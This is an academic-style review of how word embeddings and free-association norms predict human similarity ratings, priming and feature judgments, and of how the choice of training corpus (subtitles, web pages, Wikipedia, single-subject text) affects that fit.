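Torabi Asr, Zinkov and Jones (2018), in *Querying Word Embeddings for Similarity and Relatedness*, used the context vectors that researchers usually discard after training. A word's vector scores highly with the context vectors of the words that usually appear near it, so they took the cosine between the cue's word vector and the response's context vector. The nearest words to *house* by this measure included *fireplace*, *family* and *kitchen*.

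The test data were 1,169 pairs, each joining one of 100 object names to a response people gave. The best correlation with the number of times people gave a response was .26 for the mixed cosine and .23 for the ordinary one. On SimLex-999, where raters judged similarity, the ordinary cosine did better, with .44 against .34. This pattern fits the training method, but the gain on responses is small. The correlations with response counts are also all low, partly because people had produced every pair, so none of the pairs were unrelated.

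The difference is clearer in lists of neighbours. The 100 words nearest to *car* by the ordinary cosine included one of people's responses, *tires*. The 100 nearest by the mixed cosine included *tires*, *driver*, *driving* and *steering wheel*. Even so, the 30 nearest words contained only about one response per cue on average. The mixed cosine's advantage may also be smaller in ordinary free association, because people in this experiment were told to avoid words for similar things. Most psychologists download fastText files that contain no context vectors, so they would need other files or a model of their own to use the mixed cosine.

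Ratings of association also seem to depend on both kinds of information. In *Simple co-occurrence statistics reproducibly predict association ratings*, Hofmann, Biemann and colleagues had people rate the association of 900 pairs of German nouns in three studies. Skip-gram cosines explained 43% of the variance in the average ratings and CBOW cosines 35%. They also measured whether two words shared a sentence significantly more often than chance. When they tested related measures against each other, only this co-occurrence measure and the skip-gram cosine helped predict the ratings in all three studies.

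### Prompted language models

In *Which Model Mimics Human Mental Lexicon Better?*, Song, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared static vectors with BERT-type models and with language models that answered written prompts. The easiest of their five tasks gives a cue and three options: the most common human response, a response that only one person gave, and a random word. For *accept*, these were *receive*, *love* and *souls*. A harder task asks for the most common response without giving any options. The static vectors and BERT had to pick from 101,607 words, while the prompted models could answer freely. In a third task, the answer is a word linked to five others, as *air* is to *plane*, *fresh*, *water*, *breathe* and *force*. The table gives the percentage of first answers that were correct, and the fastText vectors in it were trained on Common Crawl.

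| Task | fastText | BERT-base | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most common response from three options | 83.3 | 58.3 | 86.8 | 86.7 | 79.5 |
| Name the most common response | 5.5 | 3.2 | 30.1 | 35.6 | 32.4 |
| Name the word linked to five others | 24.1 | 5.5 | 35.5 | 29.4 | 27.5 |

fastText's errors on the easiest task show what cosines can and can't do. Out of 11,431 cues, the random word had the highest cosine only 120 times, but the response that a single person had given did so 1,783 times. The vectors separate related words from unrelated ones almost perfectly. They are much less reliable at picking the related word that most people name.

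The large gap on the second task is partly due to method. A language model is prompted to produce associations, whereas a cosine is the same whatever the task, and Song and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a direct comparison difficult. In a large vocabulary, a word's nearest neighbours are also often other forms of the same word, such as *accepts* or *accepting*, which people seldom give as responses. Removing these would probably raise fastText's score. Association norms have also been on the web for years, so the language models' training data may have included some of the answers.

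The prompted models' scores of 30% to 36% are also better than they look. If 35% of people give the most common response to a cue, a randomly chosen person will match it only 35% of the time.

The other two tasks require picking the two most closely related words out of three. Static vectors did about as well as GPT-4.1 here and mostly better than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. Song and colleagues suggest that prompted models are better at similarity and static vectors at relatedness. But people's free associations include many words that are related without being similar, so the results may depend more on whether a task requires producing a word or comparing given words.

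### From a table of responses to vectors

*The "Small World of Words" German Free-Association Norms* (Aeschbach, Mata and colleagues, 2026) shows how to turn responses into vectors. Between 2012 and 2025, about 22,000 people each saw 14 to 18 cue words and gave up to three responses to each word. The main dataset has 5,877 cues, with responses from 55 people for each. Earlier norms such as the South Florida set recorded only one response per person for each cue, which leaves out many weaker associations. For example, if nearly everyone's first response to *umbrella* is *rain*, a single response reveals little else about the word.

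The responses form a table with a row for each cue and a column for each of the 85,227 different responses. Each cell contains the number of people who gave that response to that cue. Each row is a vector, and two cues have a high cosine if people respond to them with the same words, even if no one names one cue in response to the other.

Raw counts give too much weight to popular responses. The most common response in the German data is *Geld* (money), so two cues that share it may have little else in common. Aeschbach and colleagues therefore weight the counts by positive PMI, as count models do with text.

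The weighted table is still very sparse. With 55 people giving three responses each, a cue has at most 165 responses, and two closely related cues may share few of them. One remedy is singular value decomposition, which reduces the 85,227 columns to 300 and, as in LSA, can make the rows of indirectly linked cues more similar.

The other remedy is a random walk on a network of words. De Deyne, Perfors and Navarro (2016), in *Predicting human similarity judgments with distributional models*, keep only responses that also served as cues, so that each response leads on to further responses. They divide each row by its total to get a table P, which contains the probability of moving from each word to each other word in one step. Multiplying P by itself gives the probabilities for two steps, and so on. The network that includes indirect links is then

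G = I + αP + α²P² + α³P³ + … = (I − αP)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix, which represents staying at the starting word. The number α, here .75, makes longer paths count for less.

Suppose that half of all responses to *tiger* are *stripes* and 40% of responses to *stripes* are *zebra*. The probability of going from *tiger* to *zebra* by this path is .5 × .4 = .2, and the path adds .75² × .2 = .11 to the link between them, even if nobody answered *tiger* with *zebra*. De Deyne and colleagues then apply positive PMI to G and take the cosine between rows. In their English data, *tiger* had 92 different responses, and the walk added nearly 560 further links, including *zebra*, *cheetah*, *claws* and *carnivore*.

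This is a simple mathematical version of spreading activation, with human responses instead of cosines as the link strengths.

### Association-based vectors and human ratings

De Deyne and colleagues used 10,021 English cues with 300 responses each. For comparison, they trained a count model and a CBOW model on 2.16 billion words of subtitles, fiction, news, speech, web pages and simple encyclopedia articles. They tested all the models on seven sets of rated word pairs and on a new remote triads task, in which 40 people saw three words with little in common, such as *cloud*, *tennis* and *surgeon*, and picked the two most closely related. The table gives the Spearman correlations.

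| Data | Text, count | Text, CBOW | Associations, count | Associations, random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, related | .67 | .70 | .77 | .82 |
| WordSim-353, similar | .74 | .79 | .84 | .87 |
| MTurk-771 | .67 | .71 | .81 | .83 |
| SimLex-999 | .37 | .43 | .70 | .68 |
| Radinsky | .75 | .78 | .74 | .79 |
| RG65 | .78 | .83 | .93 | .95 |
| MEN | .75 | .79 | .85 | .87 |
| Remote triads | .65 | .52 | .62 | .74 |
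| Mean | .67 | .69 | .78 | .82 |

The random walk matched people's judgments better than either text model on every set, although the difference was negligible on Radinsky's word pairs. It used about 2.7 million responses, while the text models used roughly 800 times as many words. The text models also had an advantage because De Deyne and colleagues reported their results with the best-fitting window and vector length, but took the random walk's α from earlier work.

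A poor choice of text doesn't seem to explain the gap. De Deyne and colleagues also tried several sets of published vectors, and the best, GloVe vectors trained on 840 billion words, averaged .70, barely above the .69 of their own CBOW model.

The largest gap is on SimLex-999, where the association-based vectors do well even though many of the pairs are strongly associated but not similar. The cosines of these vectors depend mainly on shared responses, and a direct link between two words contributes little. The plain count version, which doesn't follow paths from word to word, did slightly better here than the random walk.

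The count version's correlation of .70 also exceeds the .67 that Hill and colleagues took as the upper limit for models, so noise in the ratings can't be the main reason CBOW reaches only .43.

Indirect links helped most with the remote triads, raising the correlation from .62 to .74. People rarely respond to *cloud* with *tennis*, and the two cues share few responses, so a program has to follow longer paths to connect them.

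Much of the association vectors' success depends on collecting three responses from each person. With only the first response, the count version's average fell from .78 to .67, no better than the text models, while the random walk's fell only from .82 to .78. The random walk averaged .77 when it used the South Florida norms and .74 when it used a British collection from the 1970s. In these comparisons, association data beat text only when they were plentiful or when the model also used indirect links.

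Aeschbach and colleagues found a larger gap in German. They compared their vectors with the German fastText vectors trained on Wikipedia and Common Crawl, and with BGE-M3, a newer model that uses the transformer architecture, as current large language models do. The table gives the mean correlation with human ratings over six datasets.

| Vectors | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Associations, singular value decomposition | .73 |
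| Associations, random walk | .71 |
| BGE-M3 | .52 |
| fastText | .49 |

The advantage of the association-based vectors differed considerably between datasets, which the means don't show. Two of the six datasets contain ratings of the same 63 animals, one from younger adults and one from older adults. Cosines from text often match human ratings poorly within a single category, as they did with birds, so these two datasets may account for much of the gap. On Gur350, another of the six, the older fastText vectors trained only on Wikipedia had reached .70 in Bojanowski and colleagues' tests, though this was a rank correlation. BGE-M3 may also have been at a disadvantage, since it normally processes words in context and here received each word alone.

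The German results are still strong evidence that people's word associations predict ratings better than the fastText vectors most researchers would download. However, fastText was somewhat better at predicting average ratings of single words, such as concreteness ratings.

### Association strength and priming

The results are different for priming. Mandera and colleagues also used association strength from the South Florida norms to predict response times for their 2,904 pairs from the Semantic Priming Project. The table shows how many percentage points of variance each measure explained beyond what frequency, length and spelling neighbours explained.

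| Measure added | Lexical decision | Reading aloud |
|---|---|---|
| Association strength | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| Best count model | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| Best CBOW model | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| Best skip-gram model | 2.1 | 0.9 |

For practical purposes, the association norms were about as good as the count and CBOW vectors in the study by Mandera and colleagues. In lexical decision, the vectors did better by only 0.2 to 0.6 points. Mandera and colleagues call the evidence for the vectors decisive, but with nearly 3,000 pairs, a very small difference is enough for that. In reading aloud, association strength did better.

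They also compared text vectors with another kind of human data, lists of features that people wrote for each concept. On 100 word pairs, cosines between these lists raised the variance explained in lexical decision from 37.0% to 42.7%, while the best count model raised it to 54.6%. The size of this difference is uncertain with so few pairs, but the result doesn't suggest that data from people are always better.

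These comparisons are compatible with De Deyne and colleagues' results, because association strength measures only the direct link from prime to target, not the shared responses and longer paths that make association-based vectors good at predicting ratings. All 2,904 pairs were also associated pairs, which narrowed the range of all the measures. The norms also contain one response per person, and with that kind of data the count version predicted ratings no better than text did.

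### Predicting one human judgment from another

Hofmann and colleagues object to explaining people's performance on one task by their performance on another, because even if associations predict similarity ratings, the associations themselves still need explaining. They argue that a psychological explanation should predict behaviour from something other than behaviour, and text qualifies because it exists independently of the experiment.

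They also object that rating every pair of words is impractical. German has over 300,000 word forms in one standard database, so this would take 90 billion ratings from each of several people. The problem is much smaller for free association, because people respond to single words. The 5,877 German cues are enough to compute cosines for more than 17 million pairs. However, these cover only words on the cue list, while fastText has vectors for millions of words and can build more from their letters.

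De Deyne and colleagues had already argued that text and associations are evidence about different things. A corpus records what people say to each other, which depends on what their listeners need to hear. For example, *yellow* is a very strong associate of *banana*, but writers seldom call a banana yellow because readers already know it. In their view, associations are closer to what speakers have in their heads. They add that brain areas involved in imagery are active while people produce associations, so the responses may draw on more than knowledge of language.

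The banana example explains well why text-based vectors miss some of what people know, but it doesn't answer the objection. Researchers can use association-based vectors to show that people's judgments have a consistent structure and to estimate how much of it a text model misses, but not to show how people acquired that structure. De Deyne and colleagues concede that their main result is in one respect unsurprising, because they trained the better models on human responses. They also point out that a model that needs billions of words of text is hardly a realistic account of human learning either.

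Responses don't directly show the mind's contents either. *Accumulating Evidence for Myriad Alternatives* (2023) describes free association as a process in which many possible responses gather evidence and those already ahead gain more. If so, many more people could give one response than another even when its link to the cue is only slightly stronger.

Text and word associations are not entirely separate sources of evidence, because associations also depend partly on the language people hear. Fourtassi (2020) trained a model on a large corpus of child language and tested it on children's responses in *Word Co-occurrence in Child-Directed Speech Predicts Children's Free Word Associations*. The results largely supported the idea that children's associations reflect which words occur together in the language around them.

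Word associations may also predict relatedness ratings well partly because people use the same mental process to produce associations and to rate word pairs, whether or not associations give the best general picture of word meaning. To rate how related two words are, people may call to mind what each word suggests and check whether the results overlap. De Deyne and colleagues themselves think that similarity judgments may rely on networks of associations.

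Behaviour that requires no judgment of meaning is a better test. Aeschbach and colleagues counted how often each German word appeared as a response to any cue and used this count to predict lexical decision times. Except among the youngest schoolchildren, the correlations had absolute values between .5 and .6, which were 12% to 48% higher than those for word frequency in subtitles. So associations can predict behaviour other than deliberate judgments. But this count measures how readily a word comes to mind overall, not which words it is linked to, and German subtitle frequencies predict response times unusually poorly.

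The better test of the links would be to predict priming with full association-based vectors instead of association strength alone. Buchanan and colleagues' data would suit this, because their priming effects for individual word pairs are reliable enough to tell good predictors from poor ones. If association-based vectors beat fastText on priming by as much as they do on ratings, their success would be much less likely to come from a process that word association shares with deliberate judgment.

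## How the choice of training text changes the fit

Association norms cover only a few thousand cue words, so most researchers will keep using vectors learned from text. The corpora they can choose from differ in size, in source (such as film dialogue, web pages or encyclopedia articles) and in whether they cover all subjects or just one. Each of these choices changes the cosines between word vectors, and a corpus that suits one kind of behaviour can be a poor choice for another.

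### How many words a person meets

Wingfield and Connell (2022), in *Understanding the role of linguistic distributional knowledge in cognition*, estimate that conversation exposes an English speaker to about 11.7 million words a year. Two hours of television a day add 2.7 million and an hour of reading adds 6.6 million, for a total of about 21 million. At that rate from the age of five, a 20-year-old would have encountered roughly 315 million words and a 60-year-old 1.15 billion.

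Reading and television habits change these totals considerably. A 20-year-old who watches three hours of television a day and never reads has encountered 237 million words, while a 60-year-old who reads for three hours a day and owns no television has encountered 1.73 billion. The table compares some widely used English corpora with the middle estimate of 21 million words a year.

| Training text | Words | Years of exposure |
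|---|---|---|
| School texts behind a well-known set of LSA vectors | 11 million | 0.5 |
| British National Corpus, writing and some speech | 100 million | 5 |
| Subtitles used by Mandera and colleagues | 385 million | 18 |
| UKWAC, pages from British websites | 2 billion | 95 |
| fastText release, Wikipedia and news | 16 billion | 760 |
| fastText release, Common Crawl | 600 billion | 28,600 |

These estimates are rough. At 21 million words a year, a twelve-year-old would have encountered about 147 million words, nearly three times what Landauer and Dumais assumed. But no reasonable estimate comes near the amount of text used to train the released fastText vectors. Mandera and colleagues calculate that someone who read for 16 hours a day from birth, at 300 words a minute, would read 1.89 billion words by the age of 18.

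### Whether more text helps

Mandera and colleagues cite two earlier studies whose findings on corpus size seem to conflict. Recchia and Jones (2009) compared a corpus of 6 million words with one of 417 million, and found that the larger corpus mattered more than a sophisticated algorithm. De Deyne, Verheyen and Storms (2015) compared samples of various sizes and concluded that size is not critical for modelling mental representations. Wingfield and Connell, however, cite the same 2015 paper as evidence that performance rises with corpus size. Both descriptions could be correct if performance keeps rising with corpus size but the gains soon become very small.

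Recchia and Jones's result is less surprising given the sizes of the corpora they compared. If a person encounters 21 million words a year, the small corpus equals about three months of exposure and the large one about 20 years. A word that occurs once in a million words appears about six times in the small corpus and about 417 times in the large one. With five neighbours on each side, six occurrences give the program 60 context words from which to learn several hundred numbers.

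For priming with common words, models trained on very different amounts of text have performed almost equally well. The LSA vectors trained on 11 million words explained 43.9% of the variance in the lexical decision times of the Semantic Priming Project, and a CBOW model that Baroni and colleagues had trained on 2.8 billion words explained 44.0%. The two methods differ, so this is not a clean test of corpus size, but using about 250 times as much text brought little benefit.

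The contents of the LSA corpus may explain its success. Mandera and colleagues point out that it consists of school texts, and most students who take part in experiments have read such books.

### Subtitles and web pages

Psychologists took an interest in subtitles because they are a good source of word frequencies. According to Mandera and colleagues, word frequencies from 50 million words of English subtitles predict lexical decision times better than frequencies from hundreds of billions of words in Google's scanned books. Film dialogue, though scripted, resembles everyday conversation more than most books do. In Polish, however, frequencies from a well-balanced collection of written texts did as well as subtitle frequencies.

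Mandera and colleagues wanted to know whether subtitles also make better vectors. Many of their comparisons mix the effects of the text and the model's settings, but they released two CBOW models that differ only in their text. One was trained on subtitles alone, and the other on subtitles plus the UKWAC web pages, which gave it about six times as much text. Both use a window of six words and 300 numbers per word.

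| Test | Subtitles | Subtitles and web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical decision, variance explained | 45.5% | 44.5% |
| Reading aloud, variance explained | 33.1% | 33.1% |
| Free association, distance from people's responses (lower is better) | .70 | .64 |
| SimLex-999, correlation | .41 | .30 |
| Synonym questions, correct answers | 66% | 85% |

In lexical decision, the subtitle vectors added 6.6 points to what frequency, length and spelling neighbours explained, and the combined vectors added 5.6. The subtitle vectors' advantage was modest, but they were trained on a sixth as much text.

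The web pages helped greatly on the synonym questions, which are the same 80 that Landauer and Dumais used and contain many uncommon words. The models' neighbours for *elephant* show why more specialised text can help on a vocabulary test and hurt elsewhere. With subtitles alone, the nearest words were *giraffe*, *tusk*, *zoo* and *hippo*. With both corpora, they were *howdah*, *tusked*, *rhinoceros* and *mahout*. Two of the three researchers had to look up *howdah* (a seat on an elephant's back) and *mahout* (an elephant's rider), and most participants in a priming experiment presumably don't know these words.

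Mandera and colleagues write that subtitles also do better at predicting free associations, but their figures for CBOW show the reverse (.70 against .64). Subtitles gave the best score for associations only among the count models.

The comparison can't fully separate the effects of corpus size and text type, because the subtitle corpus was both smaller and closer to speech. The subtitle corpus did better on tasks such as lexical decision despite being smaller, so the type of text probably matters. The combined corpus did better on others, such as synonyms, and both its extra text and its different style could have contributed.

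The Dutch results weaken the case for subtitles. On 236 word pairs from a priming experiment, CBOW models trained on 130 million words of subtitles explained 17.2% of the variance in response times on average. Those trained on 406 million words of other Dutch text explained 19.1%, and those trained on both corpora explained 20.7%. The subtitle corpus may have been too small. But the other Dutch corpus was a deliberate mixture of books, magazines, newspapers and web text, whereas UKWAC came from an automatic crawl of websites. Like the Polish word frequencies, this suggests that a balanced collection of writing may work as well as subtitles, and that the English web pages did badly for some reason other than being written text.

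### fastText trained on subtitles in 55 languages

The subs2vec collection provides fastText vectors trained on film and television subtitles in 55 languages, using the skip-gram method with letter n-grams. Its developers also trained fastText on Wikipedia and on the two corpora together, with identical settings, so only the text differs between the models. They expected the subtitle vectors to match people's judgments best, but in most tests those vectors did not.

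Models trained on subtitles and on Wikipedia correlated about equally well with human ratings of word similarity, even on the Rare Words dataset, where an encyclopedia should have had an advantage. The Wikipedia models did far better on semantic analogies, but 93% of those questions concern geography. One requires knowing that *dram*, the Armenian currency, relates to Armenia as *denar* relates to Macedonia. Few people know this, so a model that scores low on such questions may be closer to the average person.

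The developers also predicted word norms, which are people's average ratings of words. For each set of norms, they fitted a regression that predicted a word's rating from a weighted sum of the 300 numbers in its vector. They penalised large weights to reduce overfitting and tested the regression on words left out of the fitting. Subtitles and Wikipedia again did about equally well, except on ratings of how taboo or offensive a word is. The subtitle vectors predicted those markedly better, perhaps because Wikipedia's writers seldom use insults except to write about them.

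The subtitle and Wikipedia corpora differ in size within each language, so the developers divided each score by the logarithm of the corpus's word count. By this rule, a correlation of .64 from 100 million words is as good as one of .72 from a billion. The correction is crude because accuracy may not grow in proportion to the logarithm. However, a separate regression that included corpus size also showed almost no overall difference between the two kinds of text. Vectors trained on both together were usually slightly better than those trained on either alone.

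These results don't contradict the advantage that Mandera and colleagues found in lexical decision, because the subs2vec tests did not include priming. Wikipedia is also more carefully edited than a crawl of websites. The large priming study by Buchanan and colleagues would be poorly suited to comparing the two kinds of text, because its word pairs were chosen using subtitle vectors.

### Which text suits which task

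In a broader comparison, Wingfield and Connell tested 540 models on 13 sets of test data. Their three corpora were the British National Corpus, 200 million words of BBC subtitles, and UKWAC. Specialists compiled the British National Corpus to represent British English, and about a tenth of it is speech. UKWAC is 20 times as large but full of typing errors and run-together words such as *wantto*.

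Their models included both word2vec methods, several count models, and simple scores for how often two words occur near each other, which ignore whether the words have similar neighbours. They looked for settings that did well across many models instead of picking the highest single score. The table shows their recommendations for each task.

| Task | Text | Type of model | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
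| Choosing a synonym | Web pages | Skip-gram or CBOW | 1 or 3 |
| Rating similarity | Web pages | CBOW | 1 |
| Rating relatedness | Subtitles | CBOW | 10 |
| Naming things that go with an object | Subtitles | Simple co-occurrence, skip-gram or CBOW | 5 or 10 |
| Responding to a primed word | Subtitles | Count | 5 |
| Deciding whether a word is abstract or concrete | British National Corpus | Count | 3 or 5 |

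The recommendation to train on web pages for similarity ratings depends mainly on rare words. On SimLex-999 and the similar pairs of WordSim-353, subtitles did as well as web pages. On the Rare Words dataset, the web pages contained 99.2% of the test words and the subtitles only 79.7%. The British National Corpus gave the worst results even though it contained 90.1% of the test words, probably because many of them appeared there too few times.

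Wingfield and Connell agree with Mandera and colleagues that web pages suit synonym questions and subtitles suit priming. Wingfield and Connell took their subtitles from a broadcaster's professional transcripts instead of a website where volunteers upload them, so the advantage of subtitles for priming doesn't depend on one particular collection. But both teams used the same web text (UKWAC) and the same word pairs (from the Semantic Priming Project), so the result might not hold for others.

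They attribute the pattern to what they call conceptual complexity. Synonym questions involve one kind of relation, while the priming pairs range from synonyms such as *error* and *mistake* to looser connections such as *ahoy* and *ship*. They argue that high-quality text that resembles people's experience, even in smaller amounts, helps more when the relations in a task are more varied and abstract.

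This interpretation rests on very few corpora and tasks, and the tasks differ in other ways too. It is particularly uncertain for the abstract–concrete decision, which the models predicted from how close each of about 10,000 words was to *abstract* and to *concrete*, so every prediction used the same two vectors. On television, *concrete* may refer mostly to the building material, whereas a corpus with more books and lectures should contain more of the philosophical sense. The British National Corpus could have given the best predictions largely because of how these two words are used in it.

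Even if complexity is the wrong explanation, the recommendations show that the best corpus for similarity ratings may not be the best for response times.

### Text on a single subject

People may judge a bear and a bull to be similar in size when comparing animals, but very different when discussing financial markets. A static vector can't adapt to the context because it blends all the uses of a word in the training text. In *Context Matters*, Iordan, Giallanza and colleagues (2022) tried to solve this by training on text about one subject at a time.

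They collected articles using Wikipedia's category labels. The nature corpus had 70 million words from articles filed under animals, excluding those about humans. The transport corpus had 50 million words from articles filed under transport and travel. They removed any article that belonged to both. They trained skip-gram word2vec models on each corpus and compared the results with people's ratings of similarity and of features such as size.

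Several comparison models helped separate the effect of the text's subject from the effect of its amount. One was trained on all 2 billion words of English Wikipedia, another on a random 60 million of those words, and a third on about 60 million words drawn equally from nature and transport articles. The window size and vector length were chosen to suit the model trained on all of Wikipedia, which put the single-subject models at a disadvantage.

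Training on text about the relevant subject greatly improved predictions of both similarity and feature ratings, although the corpora were about 30 to 40 times smaller than all of Wikipedia. The most accurate predictions of similarity explained 60% of the variance (a correlation of about .77), which Iordan and colleagues put at 90% of the reliability of the human ratings. This result overstates the effect of the choice of text alone, because it also depends on a second method that reduces each vector to a few features relevant to the subject.

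The link between skip-gram and PMI suggests one reason why single-subject text might help. PMI is the logarithm of a context word's share of the target's neighbours divided by its share of the whole corpus. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *species* makes up 1% of the words near *bear* and *fur* makes up 0.5%. In a general corpus, *species* might be 0.02% of all words and *fur* 0.005%. Their PMI values with *bear* are log 50 = 3.9 and log 100 = 4.6, so both count heavily. In a corpus about animals, *species* might be 0.8% of all words and *fur* 0.1%, which gives log 1.25 = 0.2 and log 5 = 1.6. *Species* now hardly matters, because it appears near every animal. The vectors then mainly represent the differences between animals, which people have to judge when all the words name animals.

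Training on single-subject text may also improve the fit by removing unwanted senses. A *crane* in an article about animals is nearly always a bird. If this accounts for most of the improvement, the result is weaker evidence about how context changes people's judgments.

The method also requires the researcher to know the subject in advance and find tens of millions of words about it. Many experiments mix words from different subjects, but cosines from separately trained models are not on a common scale. Iordan and colleagues tested only two subjects, both full of concrete objects and well covered by Wikipedia. It is hard to say which articles would suit words such as *justice* or *boredom*.

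### Choosing pre-trained vectors

For many languages, researchers have little choice of training text. fastText's own releases cover the most languages, but in some of the 55 languages of subs2vec, subtitles are much more plentiful than Wikipedia articles. The subtitle corpus is about seven times as large as the Wikipedia corpus in Bosnian and Romanian, five times in Greek and Serbian, and four times in Turkish. Many of these subtitles are translations, often by anonymous volunteers, and the developers had no practical way to separate them from original dialogue. They also found suitable test data for only 19 languages, so researchers choosing a corpus in the other 36 have little more than its size to guide them.

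A corpus of a given size also contains fewer examples of each word form in languages such as Polish and Finnish, where each word has many forms. Letter n-grams partly make up for this. Another remedy is to replace every word in the corpus with its dictionary form before training. Mandera and colleagues did not do so, following earlier work on English that had found no benefit, but that finding is weak evidence about Polish because English words have few forms.

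Most models treat *New York* as two separate words. Subs2vec joined pairs that occur together unusually often into single items such as *New_York*. It made five passes through the text and joined each occurrence with a probability of 50% on each pass, so longer phrases could also form. Researchers must search for these phrases in their exact joined form. Averaging the vectors of the separate words is an easy substitute, but the average of *hot* and *dog* is a poor guide to what people think of hot dogs.

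Spelling also affects which words a model can represent. Wingfield and Connell adapted a list of about 10,000 words to their British corpora by changing 118 American spellings, such as *flavor*, and adding hyphens to 31 words, such as *smalltime*, which became *small-time*. Mandera and colleagues kept only unbroken strings of letters, so their programs would have split *small-time* into two words.

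Researchers deal with words missing from a model's vocabulary in different ways, and this can affect which model appears best. The subs2vec tests counted missing words as failures, which measures how useful a set of vectors is in practice. A model that had vectors for 80% of the test items and got all of those right scored 80%, below a model that had every word and scored 90%. Mandera and colleagues tested only words that all their models shared, which measures how good the vectors themselves are.

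The way a program splits text into words can matter as much as the choice between two reasonable models. Wingfield and Connell got 79% of the 80 synonym questions right with a count model trained on the British National Corpus. An earlier team scored 83% with the same corpus, window and kind of model. Wingfield and Connell attribute the gap, about three questions, to the other team's more elaborate way of preparing the text.

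Subtitle collections need deduplication because volunteers often upload several versions for one film. Mandera and colleagues began with 204,408 English files and kept 69,382 after removing near-duplicates and files in other languages. The subs2vec project removed repeated lines instead. This keeps different translations of the same sentence but reduces every identical "Thank you!" to a single example. People hear such phrases thousands of times, so the cleaned corpus is less repetitive than the speech it is meant to represent.

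### Variation between training runs

Training the same model twice on the same text gives different vectors, because training starts from random numbers and draws negative examples at random. Most of the difference doesn't affect similarity scores, since one run may produce a rotated copy of the other's space, and rotation leaves every cosine unchanged. But the cosines also vary somewhat from run to run.

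Iordan and colleagues trained each of their models ten times and averaged the ten cosines for each pair of words to reduce the effect of random differences between training runs. If the cosines from two runs correlated at .95, the average of ten runs would have a reliability of 10 × .95/(1 + 9 × .95) = .995 by the Spearman–Brown formula. Averaging would then raise the highest correlation to expect with noiseless human data from √.95 = .975 to √.995 = .997.

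This gain is usually too small to matter, but it can affect close comparisons. Each published fastText file comes from a single training run, so a difference of .01 between two files may be due to the random starting values rather than the text. Someone who trains models on two corpora can check this by repeating the training a few times on each.

The choice of test words usually adds more uncertainty than the choice of training run. To measure the uncertainty from test words, Iordan and colleagues drew 1,000 new samples from their word pairs, allowing the same pair to appear more than once, and recalculated the fit each time. The spread of the results shows how much a correlation might change with a different selection of pairs. This requires no new training, so anyone can do it with downloaded embeddings.

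### Choosing the text after seeing the results

Testing several sets of vectors and reporting only the one that fits best tends to overstate the fit. Suppose that ten sets all have a true correlation of .30 with some effect, and that a researcher tests them on 200 word pairs. Each observed correlation will typically be off by about .06. The errors will be similar across sets because all ten are tested on the same pairs. If the errors correlate at .8, the highest of the ten observed correlations will still average about .34, and the researcher may credit that set's training text with an advantage that doesn't exist.

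Wingfield and Connell found that the model that best predicted whether people would call a word concrete was a skip-gram model trained on web pages, with an unusual combination of settings that did not suit most of the other models. They judged it unlikely to generalise and recommended a count model trained on the British National Corpus instead. A researcher with fewer models to compare would have had no way to tell that the best model was atypical.

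The safest course is to choose the vectors before looking at the data. For priming experiments in English, vectors trained on subtitles have performed best so far, and for uncommon words a large web corpus is the obvious choice. A researcher with no good reason to prefer one corpus can choose using half of the word pairs and report the fit on the other half, or report the results for every corpus tried.

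Choosing a corpus by its fit to human judgments causes a further problem for theories of learning. Mandera and colleagues infer from their results that subtitles represent participants' experience of language better than web pages do. This is plausible, but it uses the model's success to judge the corpus, so the same success can't also count as evidence that people learn meanings from their experience the way the model does. To test that claim, researchers need to collect independent evidence of what their participants have read and heard, such as recordings of conversation or records of reading, before they compute the cosines.

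## Which properties of words and objects the vectors capture

Dolphins and alligators are fairly similar in size, but alligators are much more dangerous. The cosine between *dolphin* and *alligator* is a single number, so it can't express both facts, but the 300 numbers in each vector may contain them. Researchers isolate a single property, such as size, either by measuring where each animal's vector lies along a line from *small* to *large* or by fitting a regression that predicts people's ratings of the property from the 300 numbers.

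### Semantic projection

Psychologists in the 1950s needed people to rate every word on an axis such as size. Grand, Blank and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic projection recovers rich human knowledge of multiple object features*, get the axis from the word vectors instead. They subtract the vector at one end of the scale from the vector at the other, and then take the dot product of each animal's vector with the difference:

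d = u_large − u_small

size score of horse = u_horse · d

A higher score should mean a bigger animal. Dividing by the length of d would give the horse's exact position along the line, but it would scale every animal's score by the same factor, so the correlation with human ratings would not change.

The subtraction is essential because opposites have similar vectors. In an invented example with two-number vectors, *large* is (3, 4) and *small* is (4, 2). Their cosine is .89, and subtracting *small* from *large* gives the difference d = (−1, 2).

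| Animal | Vector | Dot product with *large* | Dot product with d |
|---|---|---|---|
| mouse | (4, 1) | 16 | −2 |
| horse | (3, 3) | 21 | 3 |
| whale | (1, 4) | 19 | 7 |

The vector for *large* alone puts the horse above the whale, because much of that vector reflects contexts that *large* shares with *small*. Subtracting the vector for *small* cancels the shared part and gives the right order. Grand and colleagues found that subtraction also helps with real vectors. The median correlation with human ratings was .06 when they used only one end of each scale and .47 when they used the difference between the two ends.

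They used three words for each end of the scale, such as *large*, *big* and *huge* against *small*, *little* and *tiny*, and averaged the nine possible differences between their vectors. This is the same as subtracting the average of one group from the average of the other. A single pair of opposites would have been unreliable, since the cosine between one difference and the average of the other eight averaged only .53.

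### Where projection works and where it fails

Grand and colleagues tested nine categories (animals, clothing, professions, weather, sports, mythological creatures, cities, American states and first names) and 17 features, including size, danger, speed, intelligence, cost and gender. Many combinations make little sense, such as the temperature of first names, so they chose 56 and later dropped four on which raters hardly agreed. For each combination, 25 people rated every item on a slider whose ends were labelled with the same words that defined the line.

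The main results come from GloVe vectors trained on 42 billion words of web text. Across the 52 remaining combinations, the median correlation was .47, and the middle half of the correlations ranged from .21 to .65. The scores ordered 65% of item pairs the same way the raters did, compared with 50% expected by chance. The median correlation was .41 for fastText, .42 for BERT and .33 for word2vec.

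Noise in the ratings explains almost none of the shortfall, because their median reliability was .94. Grand and colleagues divide each correlation by the reliability, which raises the median correlation to .52, but the standard correction divides by the square root of the reliability and gives only about .48.

Performance varied widely. The correlation was .94 for the gender of first names, −.15 for the cost of cities, and −.12 for whether professions are practiced indoors or outdoors. The size scale worked for animals and mythological creatures. The danger and gender scales worked for every category they were paired with, but the intelligence scale worked only for some.

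It is hard to say why particular combinations fail. For cities, perhaps people write *cheap* most often about expensive places, as in "cheap hotels in London". A line that works well for one category may be useless for another, so a researcher needs at least some human ratings to check it.

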